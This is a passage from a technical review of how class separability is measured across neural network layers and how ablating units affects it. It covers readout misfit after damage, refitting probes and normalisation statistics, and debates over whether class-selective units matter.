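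*Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a large review co-written by UMAP's creator, defends maps as a source of hypotheses that researchers should then test by other means. An NH score computed from the same map is not quite such a test, and Meyes and colleagues tied the score more closely to the map by choosing $k=6$ because it gave results consistent with what they saw there. Computing NH on the full activity as well would show how much of a difference between two layers comes from the mapping.

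### Telling a real difference from noise

An NH score should be compared with the value expected if activity is unrelated to class, which is about 10% for ten equally common classes and about 50% for two. Comparing layers also requires knowing how large a difference chance alone would produce. Majhi (2026), in *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations*, writes that the claim that one layer separates classes better than another is usually "an eyeball judgement with no null", meaning that nobody has checked this.

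Majhi divides the images into eight groups, measures each group under both conditions, and takes the eight differences. If the conditions don't differ, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so comparing the observed average with the averages from all 256 possible combinations of signs shows how unusual it is. The probability that all eight differences would have the same sign by chance is 2/256, or about 0.8%. Majhi compares layers and stages of training, but the same design would work for comparing an intact network with an ablated one.

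His own measure tracks how the classes' point clouds overlap as one thickens the points into balls. He reports that the original version mistakenly grew with the overall size of the activity. In 12,375 comparisons between stages of training, 5,633 changes were significant, and every significant change in the first pass through the training data was in the wrong direction because activity was growing rapidly at that stage. After he removed the dependence on scale, 2,707 significant changes remained, and the early ones were in the right direction. Scale also matters for ablation, which can easily change the overall size of activity. Uniform scaling doesn't affect NH, the GDV or the Fisher ratio, but it would affect a plain distance between class means.

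The simple measures largely agree on which classes are hard to tell apart. Majhi used three measures to rank the 45 pairs of MNIST digits by how separable they are in the raw pixels, and compared each ranking with the mistakes of a simple classifier. The rank correlation was 0.86 for the share of neighbours from the wrong class, 0.83 for probe error and 0.74 for the Fisher ratio.

Agreement on one kind of data may not carry over to another. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (2026) examined measures that don't use class labels in 260 models, and found that their reliability depended strongly on the architecture and what the model was trained to do. Averages over all the models hid this dependence.

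### Separability in undamaged networks

In intact image classifiers, separability is usually much higher near the output than near the input. Alain and Bengio attached probes to ResNet-50, a network trained to sort photographs into a thousand classes. Probe error was 99% at the input, 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last. The error rose only once between those points, by one percentage point. The later layers gave the probe more inputs, which could explain part of the improvement, but error also fell from 77% to 51% across six blocks with the same number of feature maps.

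Other measures show a similar rise. In Majhi's ResNet-56, trained on CIFAR-10, the share of a point's five nearest neighbours that came from the other class of a pair fell from 36% near the input to 3% in the last hidden layer, which corresponds to a rise in NH from 64% to 97%. The Fisher ratio rose from 0.5 to 10. Meyes and colleagues also found that NH increased with depth in their intact network for Japanese characters.

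The shape of the rise is less consistent. He and Su found that fuzziness falls by roughly the same factor in every layer:

$$D_l\approx\rho^{\,l}D_0$$

Here $D_0$ is the fuzziness of the raw images and $D_l$ is the fuzziness after $l$ layers. In a 20-layer network trained on pictures of clothing, $\rho$ was 0.818, so the fuzziness halved about every three and a half layers. But this result comes from training images after long training, and the pattern disappeared without batch normalisation.

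Schilling and colleagues got a different curve using test images and fully connected networks with 15 hidden layers. On handwritten digits, the GDV fell from the start, to about −0.4. On garments, its rapid fall began after two layers. On CIFAR-10, it began after five, and separability sometimes got worse in those first five layers. They suggest that complex images need preparatory transformations before the classes can be separated.

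In some networks, classes become less separable in later layers, at least by some measures. In a transformer that Majhi trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, NH and the Fisher ratio improved between the sixth block and the last hidden layer, but his overlap measure worsened from 0.31 to 0.39, on a scale where 1 means no separation beyond chance. A transformer pretrained on other images showed no such reversal. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) tracked seven concepts, such as negation and sentiment, through the layers of 35 language models and found that separation often peaks more than once. A dip from one layer to the next is therefore not in itself a sign of damage, and researchers need to compare an ablated network's profile with that of the intact network.

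### More separable without more information

The rise with depth looks paradoxical. In a plain chain of layers, each layer receives only what the previous one passes on, so it cannot learn anything new about the image. The data processing inequality puts this formally:

$$I(C;H_{l+1})\le I(C;H_l)$$

where $I(C;H_l)$ is the mutual information between the class $C$ and the activity $H_l$ of layer $l$, or how much knowing the activity reduces uncertainty about the class. How can classes become more separable if information about them can only stay the same or shrink?

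Separability measures how easily simple methods, such as drawing a linear boundary or comparing neighbouring points, can use the information in a representation, while mutual information measures how much an ideal decoder of unlimited complexity could extract. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a picture of a lion and the same file printed as hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person could quickly recognize the lion only from the picture.

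A layer can make classes easier to separate without adding information about them. Suppose a network has two inputs, with class A consisting of (0, 0) and (1, 1) and class B of (1, 0) and (0, 1), all equally common. No straight line separates the classes, and a linear probe gets at most three of the four inputs right. A layer with two ReLU units, $h_1=\max(0,x_1-x_2)$ and $h_2=\max(0,x_2-x_1)$, maps both A inputs to (0, 0) and leaves the B inputs at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The line $h_1+h_2=0.5$ now separates the classes, and NH with $k=1$ rises from 0% to 50%. The layer preserves the one bit of information about the class but loses some information about the input, because the two A inputs can no longer be distinguished.

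Class separability can increase across layers even without training. In a small digit classifier with random, untrained weights, Alain and Bengio found that probe error fell from 8% to 2% over the layers, with the largest improvement at the first ReLU. A rise in separability at a layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer has learned anything about the classes, unless the researcher compares it with the rise at the same layer before training.

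The inequality applies to whole layers, not single units. In the two-input example, neither input alone carries any information about the class, but each ReLU unit carries about 0.31 bits. Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022), in *Prune and distill*, measured class information per unit in VGG-16, a trained image classifier. It stayed low for about half the depth, rose through the last convolutional layers and jumped in the fully connected ones. The accuracy of linear classifiers on samples of 100 units rose with it.

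The data processing inequality also holds after an ablation. If each layer receives input only from the layer before it, later layers cannot restore class information that the damaged layer no longer passes on, but they can still use the remaining information to make the classes easier to separate.

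## What damage in one layer does to class separability in later layers

In 2020, Meyes and colleagues found that damaging a network clearly reduced class separability only in the output layer. Through the hidden layers, the classes stayed about as separate as before. This is surprising because disabling units in an early layer leaves later layers with less information, so one would expect the classes to overlap more in every later layer.

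### Half a layer at a time

The experiments used the same small convolutional network, trained on three sets of images: the handwritten digits of MNIST, the handwritten Japanese characters of Kuzushiji-MNIST (KMNIST) and the garments of Fashion-MNIST. The intact networks classified 99.0%, 95.3% and 91.2% of the test images correctly. Silencing a small fraction of a layer's units barely changed these accuracies, so the reported results are for silencing half the units in one layer. The accuracy losses are averages over 100 random draws of units.

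The classes' initial separability does not fully explain the uneven losses. In the digit network, sevens lost the most and threes the least, although the two digits are equally well separated on a map of the raw images.

Meyes and colleagues looked for properties of a class that might explain such differences. They correlated each class's error before the damage with its loss afterwards. They also compared each class's neighbourhood hit (NH) in the raw images with the number of units that respond most selectively to the class and the number whose ablation affects it most selectively.

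| Correlation over ten classes | Digits | Japanese characters | Garments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error before damage, loss after it | 0.26 (p = 0.47) | 0.60 (p = 0.07) | 0.48 (p = 0.16) |
| NH, number of units selective for the class | 0.28 (p = 0.44) | 0.30 (p = 0.40) | 0.61 (p = 0.06) |
| NH, number of units with the most selective effect on the class | −0.31 (p = 0.38) | 0.50 (p = 0.14) | 0.68 (p = 0.03) |

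One of the nine results passes the usual significance threshold of 0.05. If no real relationship existed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be 37%. Meyes and colleagues also warn that ten classes is a small sample. These results are therefore weak evidence that harder classes are more fragile, although that may well be true.

### Classes that stay apart and still fail

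Silencing units in the first convolutional layer of the KMNIST network lowered accuracy by 30.9 percentage points for class 1 and by 0.4 for class 2. NH, computed on a UMAP map of each later layer to see where the damage took effect, hardly changed in the hidden layers. In the output layer, the misclassified images, most of them from class 1, no longer fell into separate clusters.

Class 2 showed the opposite pattern. The intact network grouped images of this class into a single cluster and the damaged network did not, yet accuracy on the class was almost unchanged. Meyes and colleagues report similar effects in the digit and garment networks, using maps from one random draw of units for each network.

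A network can stop recognizing a class that its hidden layers still separate from others. In a toy case, a single late unit has an activity of 3 ± 0.3 for images of class A and 1 ± 0.3 for images of class B, and the readout answers A whenever the activity exceeds 2. An earlier unit adds 1.5 to the late unit's sum on every image. Ablating the earlier unit subtracts 1.5 before the ReLU, so the late unit's activity falls to about 1.5 for class A and about 0 for class B. Both values are below the readout's threshold, although the late unit's activity still distinguishes the classes.

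| | Intact | Damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Activity for class A | 3 ± 0.3 | 1.5 ± 0.3 |
| Activity for class B | 1 ± 0.3 | 0 |
| NH | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on A and B, threshold at 2 | 100%, 100% | 0%, 100% |
| Accuracy on A and B, threshold refitted to 0.6 | – | 100%, 100% |

Ablating a unit can cause a strongly class-specific loss without removing any information. Suppose that ablating a unit eliminates class A from the network's answers and leaves class B untouched, but the unit had the same activity on every image. The result looks like the loss of a unit that served A, though the unit conveyed nothing about either class. Replacing its activity with its mean would have done no harm, because the mean equals the activity it had on every image.

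The toy case does not explain the drop in NH at the output. Suppose the two output scores were the late unit's activity minus 2 and the negative of that value. A and B would still be separated at the output, although both would be on the same side of the boundary. For separability to fall, the readout must discard the differences that remain.

In an example from *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026), a layer holds a yes-or-no label $y$ twice, as $h=(y,y)$, and the readout uses only the first number. Damage that sets the first number to zero leaves $(0,y)$. The layer still separates the two classes perfectly, but the output is now the same for both. A new readout can recover the label from the second number. The last layer of the KMNIST network turns 512 activities into ten scores, so it could ignore many surviving differences in the same way.

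### Competing explanations

Meyes and colleagues conclude that ablation affects the whole network "in a holistic manner", because relative positions in the activity maps are mostly preserved. This is hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures, since damage that affected everything alike should not lower accuracy by 30.9 points for one class and 0.4 for another. All classes may shift together, with those closest to a decision boundary failing first, but this is the same explanation as in the toy case, where a fixed readout no longer fits the activity it receives.

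They also suggest that the network represents strongly distinguishing features redundantly, so that these survive while subtler features are lost. But the output layer receives only the activity of the last hidden layer. If the failing images of class 1 needed subtle features that had been lost, they should already have been hard to separate in that layer. So this explanation works only if NH failed to detect a real loss of separability in the hidden layers.

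The damage to class 1 could have lowered the overall NH, depending on where the misclassified images moved. KMNIST has 1,000 test images per class, so class 1 lost about 309 correct answers out of some 10,000. If each of these images had landed alone among images of other classes, the overall NH would have fallen by about 3 points, and by up to 3 more because each would also count as a wrong neighbour for the images around it. If they had moved together, their six nearest neighbours would mostly have been one another, and NH would hardly have changed. An NH score for class 1 alone would have been more informative.

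The maps may also make the layers look more alike than they are, because Meyes and colleagues started every map from the same layout of the raw images. Still, the measure did change in the output layer, so it can detect damage of this size.

The redundancy and misfit explanations overlap. If a new readout can recover a class after damage, the remaining units must carry enough information about it, which is a kind of redundancy. The dispute is about whether the network's own readout can use this information.

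A simple test would be to train a new final layer on the damaged network's last hidden layer. If accuracy on class 1 recovered, the old readout was the problem. If it did not, the hidden layer no longer held the information in a form a linear readout could use, and NH had not reflected the loss. Meyes and colleagues do not report this test, but their project page, *Neuron Populations and Network Ablation*, has the code and data needed to run it.

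Some of the single-unit lesions that Meyes and colleagues described in 2019 look like misfit. In their small digit classifier, silencing unit 3 lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 percentage points but raised accuracy on fives by 5.7. Removing a unit can easily shift the scores so that some borderline images are now classified as fives, even though it adds no information about fives.

Silencing unit 20 lowered accuracy by 14.6 points and mainly affected images of 1, 6 and 9 that lie close together on a t-SNE map. That map shows the raw images, coloured by whether the damaged network classified them correctly, so it shows which images the network misclassified but not what happens to them in later layers. These lesions were also chosen from 20 units because their effects were striking or instructive, so they are weak evidence of how common each pattern is.

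### Refitting the readout after damage

Later studies have retrained part of a network after damage. Their results can be split in two:

$$A_0-A_{\text{fixed}}=(A_0-A_{\text{refit}})+(A_{\text{refit}}-A_{\text{fixed}})$$

Here $A_0$ is the accuracy before the damage, and $A_{\text{fixed}}$ and $A_{\text{refit}}$ are the accuracies after it with the old readout and a refitted one, respectively. The first bracket is the accuracy that a readout of this type can no longer recover, and the second is the accuracy lost to misfit between the old readout and the changed activations.

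*Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology* (2026) contains the figures needed to work out how much of a drop in probe accuracy comes from misfit, though for noisy images rather than ablation. It replaces part of the image classifier AlexNet with networks modelled on the branches of nerve cells. For one of these networks, linear probes reached 34.9% accuracy on clean images. With noise added, the same probes reached 17.0% and refitted probes reached 24.7%. Misfit therefore accounted for 7.7 of the 17.9 points lost.

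*Input-Layer Starvation* (Biswas, 2026) comes closer to the KMNIST experiment. Biswas studied a small convolutional network that sorts internet traffic into 34 types, nearly all of them attacks. He pruned the smallest 80% of the weights in each layer, then briefly retrained the rest. Nearly half of the 64 filters in the first layer lost all their input, which resembles silencing half a layer.

The average F1 score across classes fell from 0.542 to 0.271. F1 combines how many members of a class the network finds with how often it is right when it names that class. Seventeen classes suffered materially, while large classes barely changed. In one network, the share of one type of flood attack that it recognized fell from 68% to zero.

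Biswas then fitted new probes to the last hidden layer of the damaged networks. For every measurable collapsed class, the probe still ranked a random member of the class above a random non-member more than 90% of the time, almost as often as before the damage. Training only a new final layer raised the F1 score to 0.526. By the formula above, about 94% of the loss was misfit.

He traced the misfit to batch normalisation in the first layer, where the mean it subtracts was wrong by up to 0.77 standard deviations in a few channels. Recomputing the normalisation statistics without changing any weights brought the score back to 0.502 and reduced the number of damaged classes from seventeen to one. Correcting the means alone produced the whole gain. This closely resembles the toy case, in which a constant shift in an early sum made one class disappear.

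The parallel is limited because the wrong means arose during the retraining after pruning. Immediately after pruning, the score was 0.008, and recomputing the statistics did not help. Misfit also did not always account for as much of the loss. The same correction recovered 44 to 65% of the loss in a fully connected network whose input layer Biswas had pruned, and 38% in a convolutional network trained on other traffic data.

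Saikumar and Varghese (2025), in *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning*, removed the smallest 80% of the weights from ResNet-152, a deep image classifier, and its accuracy fell to 0.9%. Recomputing the normalisation statistics, which no longer fitted the pruned network, raised accuracy to 68.2% without any retraining.

Their explanation is that a pruned layer's activity varies less, while the next normalisation step still divides by the old standard deviation. If every layer keeps 90% of the variance, about 7% remains after 25 layers ($0.9^{25}$). Small distortions can thus grow with depth, which Meyes and colleagues suspected had happened to class 1. NH would detect this fault poorly, because shrinking all distances in a layer equally leaves NH unchanged, even when the final scores have become so similar that the network gives nearly every image the same answer.

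Saikumar and Varghese removed 90% of the weights from a smaller network, ResNet-20, and accuracy fell from 91.6% to 11.8%. The new statistics raised it to 49.2%, recovering a little under half of the loss. Some of the remaining loss may also be due to misfit, since new statistics can only shift and rescale each channel.

Refitting the last layer can also fail to bring a class back, even when the ablated unit carried no information about it. If the damage in the toy case subtracts 3.5 instead of 1.5, both classes fall below zero, the ReLU turns both into zero, and no new threshold can tell them apart. Adding 3.5 back before the ReLU would restore both classes. The ablated unit therefore carried no class information, but the misfit caused by removing it led the ReLU to destroy the information that separated the classes.

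A failed refit of the last layer doesn't prove that the ablated units carried the missing information, because shifts in the intermediate layers could also explain the failure. To test this, one has to repair those shifts before refitting, or avoid most of them by choosing a better replacement value than zero. *PERP* (2023) reports that adjusting the normalisation layers recovered much of the lost performance in pruned ResNet-50 networks.

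Research on unlearning, in which developers adjust a trained network to forget certain data, has also found failed outputs alongside readable hidden layers. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 after four methods had reduced accuracy on one class to nearly zero. New linear probes still recognized between 70% and 83% of that class's images. After retraining, however, the forgotten class was no longer linearly separable, so not every trained network would give such high scores.

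*An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) adds that images of the forgotten class still cluster around their own mean, but the final layer's weights for the class no longer align with that mean. Unlearning methods deliberately target the output, so these results don't show how often accidental damage has the same effect. They do show that a network can almost completely stop predicting a class while the class remains mostly readable from the hidden layers.

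### Random damage and modules

Meyes and colleagues describe ablation as holistic, but also conclude that class representations are localised in specific layers or groups of neurons. These claims do not strictly contradict each other, because the first is about how activity changes after damage and the second is about which parts of the network each class depends on. But silencing random halves of layers gives rather little support to either claim.

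Random ablation is a weak test of modularity because it hits every module in proportion to its size. Suppose a layer has $N$ units and one class has a private module of $m$ of them. If a researcher silences a random half of the layer, the module loses half its units on average, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{4m}\cdot\frac{N-m}{N-1}}$$

In a layer of 512 units with a module of 51 for each class, silencing a random half of the units typically removes 50 ± 7% of each module, so it would damage all the classes at once even if the layer were perfectly modular. In a layer of 64 feature maps with six per class, the figure is 50 ± 20%, and a single random draw can damage some classes noticeably more than others.

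Averaging over many random ablations can hide whether each class depends on its own units. Suppose a layer has 20 units, two for each of ten classes, and each unit is responsible for half of its class's images. Ablating a random half of the layer removes both units of a given class in 24% of draws, one in 53% and neither in 24%. In a single draw, some classes vanish and others are unharmed, but over 100 draws every class loses about 50 points on average. A layer in which all classes share all units, and each loses 50 points in every draw, would have the same averages. The spread between draws would distinguish the two cases, so it would be worth reporting alongside the means.

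Other researchers use random ablation as a baseline for targeted damage. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) silences the 26 class-specific neurons shared by classical music and jazz in a general-purpose audio model. Removing class-specific neurons affected particular classes more clearly than removing randomly chosen ones, which had no effect in one comparison and caused small, scattered changes in another. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) silences clusters of units and measures the gap between the most and least affected classes. Comparing that gap with the gap for random groups of units shows whether the clusters are more specialised than expected by chance.

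The losses from different layers also aren't shares of a class's representation, because each layer feeds the next. Meyes and colleagues stack these losses in one bar per class, which makes them look like shares. Suppose sevens depend on one private unit in each of three layers. Silencing any one of those units loses every seven, so the three losses are 100 points each and add up to 300. If a random half of each layer were silenced instead, the average loss would be 50 points per layer, and the bar would have three equal segments. This could be mistaken for a representation spread evenly over the network, although sevens have a single private path through it.

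An uneven bar also has more than one explanation. If the second layer held two copies of the unit for sevens, a random half of the layer's units would include both in only about a quarter of draws, and that layer's segment would shrink to 25 points. The class would then appear to depend less on the layer in which it has the most units. Large losses after damage to the last convolutional layer don't establish that the network stores sevens there, because sevens could have less redundancy in that layer or the readout could be more sensitive to shifts in it.

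### Readable information and used information

Refitted probes show what information is available in a layer, but not whether the network uses it. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) compared availability and use directly in four image classifiers. For each class and each layer, they sorted the units into 16 groups of equal size by how much more they responded to that class than to others and how active they were overall. They trained a linear probe on each group, then silenced the group by setting its output to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of the classes.

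How well probes could read a class from a group of units only weakly matched how much silencing that group harmed recognition of the class. Probes did best on the units that most favoured the class and on those that most favoured other classes, but silencing the units that favoured other classes had no effect on recognition. Silencing the units that were both highly selective and highly active usually did by far the most harm. In one layer of AlexNet, this lowered the rank of the correct answer by nearly 300 places for images of bookcases. For images of the junco, a small bird, silencing any one group in any layer lowered it by no more than 60 places.

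Hayne and colleagues conclude that probes may identify features that hardly affect performance. That seems right for units that favour other classes, but the role of activity is less certain. Setting a unit to zero shifts the next layer's summed inputs in proportion to the unit's mean activation, so the most active units cause the largest shifts regardless of what information they carry. Repeating the experiment with each unit set to its mean instead of zero would show how much of the effect of activity remains without this average shift.

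A network can also use activity from which probes recover little. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers trained to count objects. These models process an image as a set of patches. In middle layers, replacing the activity of patches that showed objects changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. Those patches may have passed on intermediate results that a later layer turned into a count. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the patches that showed objects, but replacing their activity no longer changed the answer.

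Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, compared the activity of single units with what they contribute to the output. To measure contributions they used the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. One adds the units to the network one at a time, in many different orders, and notes how much the output changes when unit $i$ joins those already present. Its contribution is the average change:

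$$\phi_i=\mathbb{E}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The set $S$ contains the units that come before $i$ in a random order, and $v$ is the output with only those units working. The contributions of all units add up to the output of the full network minus the output with no units working.

If the output is the plain sum of the units' activities, each unit's contribution equals its activity. This no longer holds when a later step applies a nonlinear function to the sum. For example, suppose two units produce the output $\tanh(x_1+x_2)$, which levels off at 1. With $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$, the first unit contributes 0.76. If $x_2$ rises to 1, the first unit contributes only 0.48, although its activity has not changed.

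Fakhar and colleagues then analysed a small recurrent network that continues a chaotic time series and in which training adjusts only the readout weights. The activity of one unit, number 32, stayed between −0.0003 and 0.007, so it looked almost silent, but its contribution to the output was considerable. The unit with the largest readout weight varied little in activity but a lot in contribution, and the unit with the smallest weight showed the reverse. The same pattern appeared in 50 repetitions with different random starts. The layer's activity alone could not have revealed which units mattered, because a unit's contribution also depended on the readout weights. This applies to classifiers too, although this network made predictions and had no classes to separate.

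A test of whether a network needs the information a probe can read has to remove all of that information. Jiang did this in transformers and other sequence models, with tasks such as tracking whether the number of ones so far is odd. Removing only the direction a probe had found lowered one transformer's accuracy on a bracket-counting task by almost a third, but a refitted probe still read the answer perfectly. So he kept fitting new probes and removing their directions until no probe did better than guessing or he had removed 100 directions.

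On two of the tasks, removing these directions eliminated between 78% and 98% of the above-chance accuracy in nine of ten model-task combinations. Removing the same number of random directions eliminated at most 4%. In those nine combinations, the model clearly used the readable information, even though removing a single direction had almost no effect on accuracy.

The tenth combination was the Mamba model on the odd-or-even task, where results varied widely between training runs. In one run, a newly trained linear probe scored 51.4% after the removal of 23 directions, barely above chance, but the network still solved the task as well as before. It was therefore using information that the linear probe could not detect.

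## Damage to single classes and the role of class-selective units

A class-selective unit responds strongly to one class, such as images of the digit seven, and hardly at all to others. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers tested whether networks need such units to recognize the classes they respond to. Their results appeared to conflict, and much of the conflict arose because some studies measured accuracy over all classes while others measured it for each class.

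### A measure of class selectivity

Morcos and colleagues borrowed a measure from neuroscience. They average a unit's activity over the test images of each class (for a feature map, also over all its positions) and compute

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the highest class average and $\mu_{-\max}$ is the average over all the other classes. A unit with an average activity of 6 for sevens and 2 for the other digits has a selectivity of $(6-2)/(6+2)=0.5$. The measure is 0 if all class averages are equal and 1 if the unit is active for one class only.

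Selectivity differs from information about the class, as Morcos and colleagues point out. The table shows three units in a network that classifies ten equally common digits. Each unit has the same activity on every image of a given digit.

| Activity of the unit | Selectivity | Information about the class |
|---|---|---|
| 6 for sevens, 0 for the rest | 1 | 0.47 bits |
| 6 for sevens, 5 for the rest | 0.09 | 0.47 bits |
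| 6 for five digits, 0 for the other five | 0.38 | 1 bit |

The first two units identify sevens equally well, and the third, which is far from fully selective, carries the most information. Selectivity also doesn't depend on the size of the activity. A unit whose activity is 0.01 for sevens and 0 for everything else has a selectivity of 1, though it might barely affect later layers.

The formula also assumes that activity is never negative, which holds after a ReLU. For networks whose units can have negative activity, *Feature contamination* (2024) uses a variant with absolute values in the denominator.

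### Selective units that a network hardly misses

Morcos and colleagues set one unit at a time to zero and measured how the network's loss on test images changed. They did this in a fully connected network for MNIST digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer network for the thousand classes of ImageNet. They then compared how the units ranked by selectivity and by damage.

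In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, so the two were barely related, and the loss of many highly selective units had minimal effect. In the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less damage. Early layers accounted for most of this negative correlation, while later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units was no more harmful than removing other units. Results were similar when selectivity was replaced with mutual information, which also identifies units that carry information about several classes.

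They concluded that selectivity is a poor guide to importance, and suggested that highly selective units might even harm a network. If so, explaining a network by finding the images that most activate its most selective units may be misleading. They measured selectivity only for classes, and noted that selectivity for features such as edges or textures might be different.

### The cost to one class

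*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) confirmed that removing one unit barely changes overall accuracy, but also found that it can greatly reduce accuracy on particular classes. One of the networks tested was AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit in its last convolutional layer that responds mainly to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

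These results are compatible because overall accuracy is the average over all classes, if each has the same number of test images:

$$\text{overall drop}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\text{drop}_c$$

Losing 23 points on one of the $C=365$ classes lowers the overall figure by only 0.06 points. The overall drop of 0.2 points corresponds to 73 points summed over all classes. Youth hostels and bedrooms account for 38 of these, leaving an average of 0.1 points for each of the other 363 classes.

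The bed unit was one of many whose removal lowered accuracy on particular classes. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, but removing any single unit in the layers examined changed overall accuracy by less than 1 point.

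Zhou and colleagues also found that removing more selective units caused smaller drops in overall accuracy but larger drops for the most affected class. This fits the averaging formula, since removing a unit that contributes to only one or two classes can severely reduce accuracy on those classes and still lower overall accuracy less than removing a unit that contributes a little to a hundred classes. So Morcos and colleagues were right that selectivity poorly predicts overall damage, but they went too far in suggesting that this makes selective units unimportant.

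Selectivity is less reliable for predicting which class a unit's ablation will damage most. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on three networks to predict this from a unit's selectivity for each of the 365 classes, then tested it on two other networks. It was right for 38% of the units, which is far better than guessing.

How concentrated the damage is in single classes depends on the training method as well as the task. When Zhou and colleagues trained the last convolutional layer with dropout, the largest drop in accuracy on any one class became smaller for every unit in the layer. Batch normalisation also reduced these drops, but by less.

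### How large a drop can chance produce?

The largest of 365 class drops will usually be positive even if a unit matters to no class in particular. Removing any unit changes some borderline answers, and in some classes, more correct answers will be lost than gained by luck. Suppose a share $q$ of the answers in each class changes, with gains and losses equally likely. If a class has $n$ test images, its drop has a standard deviation of

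$$\sqrt{q/n}$$

and the largest of 365 independent drops is typically about 2.9 times that. Zhou and colleagues say they had 200 test images per class. A later study of the same collection of photographs, described below, puts the number at 100, so the table gives both.

| Share of answers that change | Largest drop by chance, 200 images per class | Largest drop by chance, 100 images per class |
|---|---|---|
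| 4% | 4 points | 6 points |
| 10% | 7 points | 9 points |

Drops of 15, 23 and 50 points are well beyond this range. Chance is also unlikely to explain why removing a bed detector harms accuracy on bedrooms and youth hostels. But the claim that more than half of the units each lower some class's accuracy by over 10 points when removed is less secure, since chance could account for much of a drop that size.

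The problem is worse when researchers choose units by how much damage their removal does. Zhou and colleagues removed units one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. On average, the first five removals lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points and the first ten by more than 40, while removing random units had a negligible effect. Zhou and colleagues do not mention using separate images to choose the units and to measure the damage.

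Suppose a class has 200 images and each removal changes the network's answers on 4% of them at random. Removing the most harmful of the layer's 256 units would then appear to lower the class's accuracy by about 4 percentage points purely by chance, and five such choices in a row could add up to as much as 20 points. The random baseline does not correct for this, because its units were not selected for their effect. A better test would choose the units on one set of images and measure the damage on another.

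### Ski resorts without snow

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) used such a design in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. They studied VGG-16, a deeper convolutional network that classified the same 365 kinds of place, and removed some of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer. For a given class, they ranked the units by how much removing each one harmed the network's recognition of that class on training images. They then removed the top-ranked units together and tested the network on new images.

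They measure accuracy for a class by averaging the share of its images that the network recognizes and the share of other images that it correctly rejects, so guessing gives 50%.

| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| the 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| the other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

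If the network rarely mistakes other places for ski resorts, the first three figures mean it recognized roughly 63%, 28% and 7% of the ski resorts. Across classes, removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 instead lowered it by only 3.6 points.

This is strong evidence that a few units carry most of what the network uses for a class. But other classes use those units too, so they are not a separate module. The four most important units for ski resorts respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees, which appear in many other scenes. With 20 important units for each of 365 classes and only 512 units in total, each unit is among the top 20 for about 14 classes on average. Bau and colleagues found that units important to many classes also match human concepts such as "snow" or "airplane" better than units important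 to one class or none. Each class's representation is therefore distributed over a limited number of shared units.

A class can depend on its own combination of units even when it shares the individual units with other classes. Removing the 20 most important units for ski resorts hardly lowered overall accuracy, so most other classes must not have depended on that combination, even though individual units in it contributed to several of them.

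Neither study refitted the later layers after an ablation, so information about the class may still be present in the rest of the layer.

### Within a layer and across layers

Amjad and colleagues found that selective units can also seem unimportant because selectivity and damage both change with depth. They trained fully connected networks, with two hidden layers of 100 units for digits and for garments, and four hidden layers of 250, 500, 250 and 500 units for CIFAR-10. They trained 50 networks with different random starting weights for each digit and garment setting, and 35 for each CIFAR-10 setting, so that their results would not depend on a single network.

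For each unit, they mostly recorded only whether it was on or off for an image. From this they calculated how much its state varied, how much information it gave about the class, and a new measure of selectivity:

$$\max_{y}\sum_{t}P(t\mid y)\log_2\frac{P(t\mid y)}{P(t)}$$

Here $t$ is the unit's state and $y$ is the class. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the unit's behaviour for class $y$ differs from its behaviour on all images. It is 3.3 bits for a unit that is on for every seven and off for everything else. It is 1 bit for a unit that is on for five of the ten digits, although that unit carries more information about the class.

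They then removed more and more units, starting with those that had either the highest or the lowest values, and compared the damage with that from random removal. When they ranked all the units of a digit network together, removing those with the least class information did more damage than removing units at random. The difference was small in networks trained with a penalty on large weights and severe in networks trained with dropout. This would suggest that uninformative units are more important than informative ones.

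The reason is that units in the first layer mostly have low class information, because they respond to general features that the second layer combines into more class-specific ones. Removing the network's least informative units therefore removes much of the first layer. In networks trained with dropout, this removed almost the entire first layer before any units in the second.

The relationship was different when Amjad and colleagues ranked each layer separately. In the first hidden layer of the garment networks, removing the most informative or selective units did more damage than random removal, and removing the least informative or selective did less. Removing units from the first layer also did more damage than removing them from the second, where removing the 50 lowest-ranked units had hardly any effect.

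A trend that holds within each group and reverses when the groups are combined is known as Simpson's paradox. Suppose a network has two layers of three units each, and removing each unit costs the following number of points of accuracy:

| | Selectivity | Accuracy lost |
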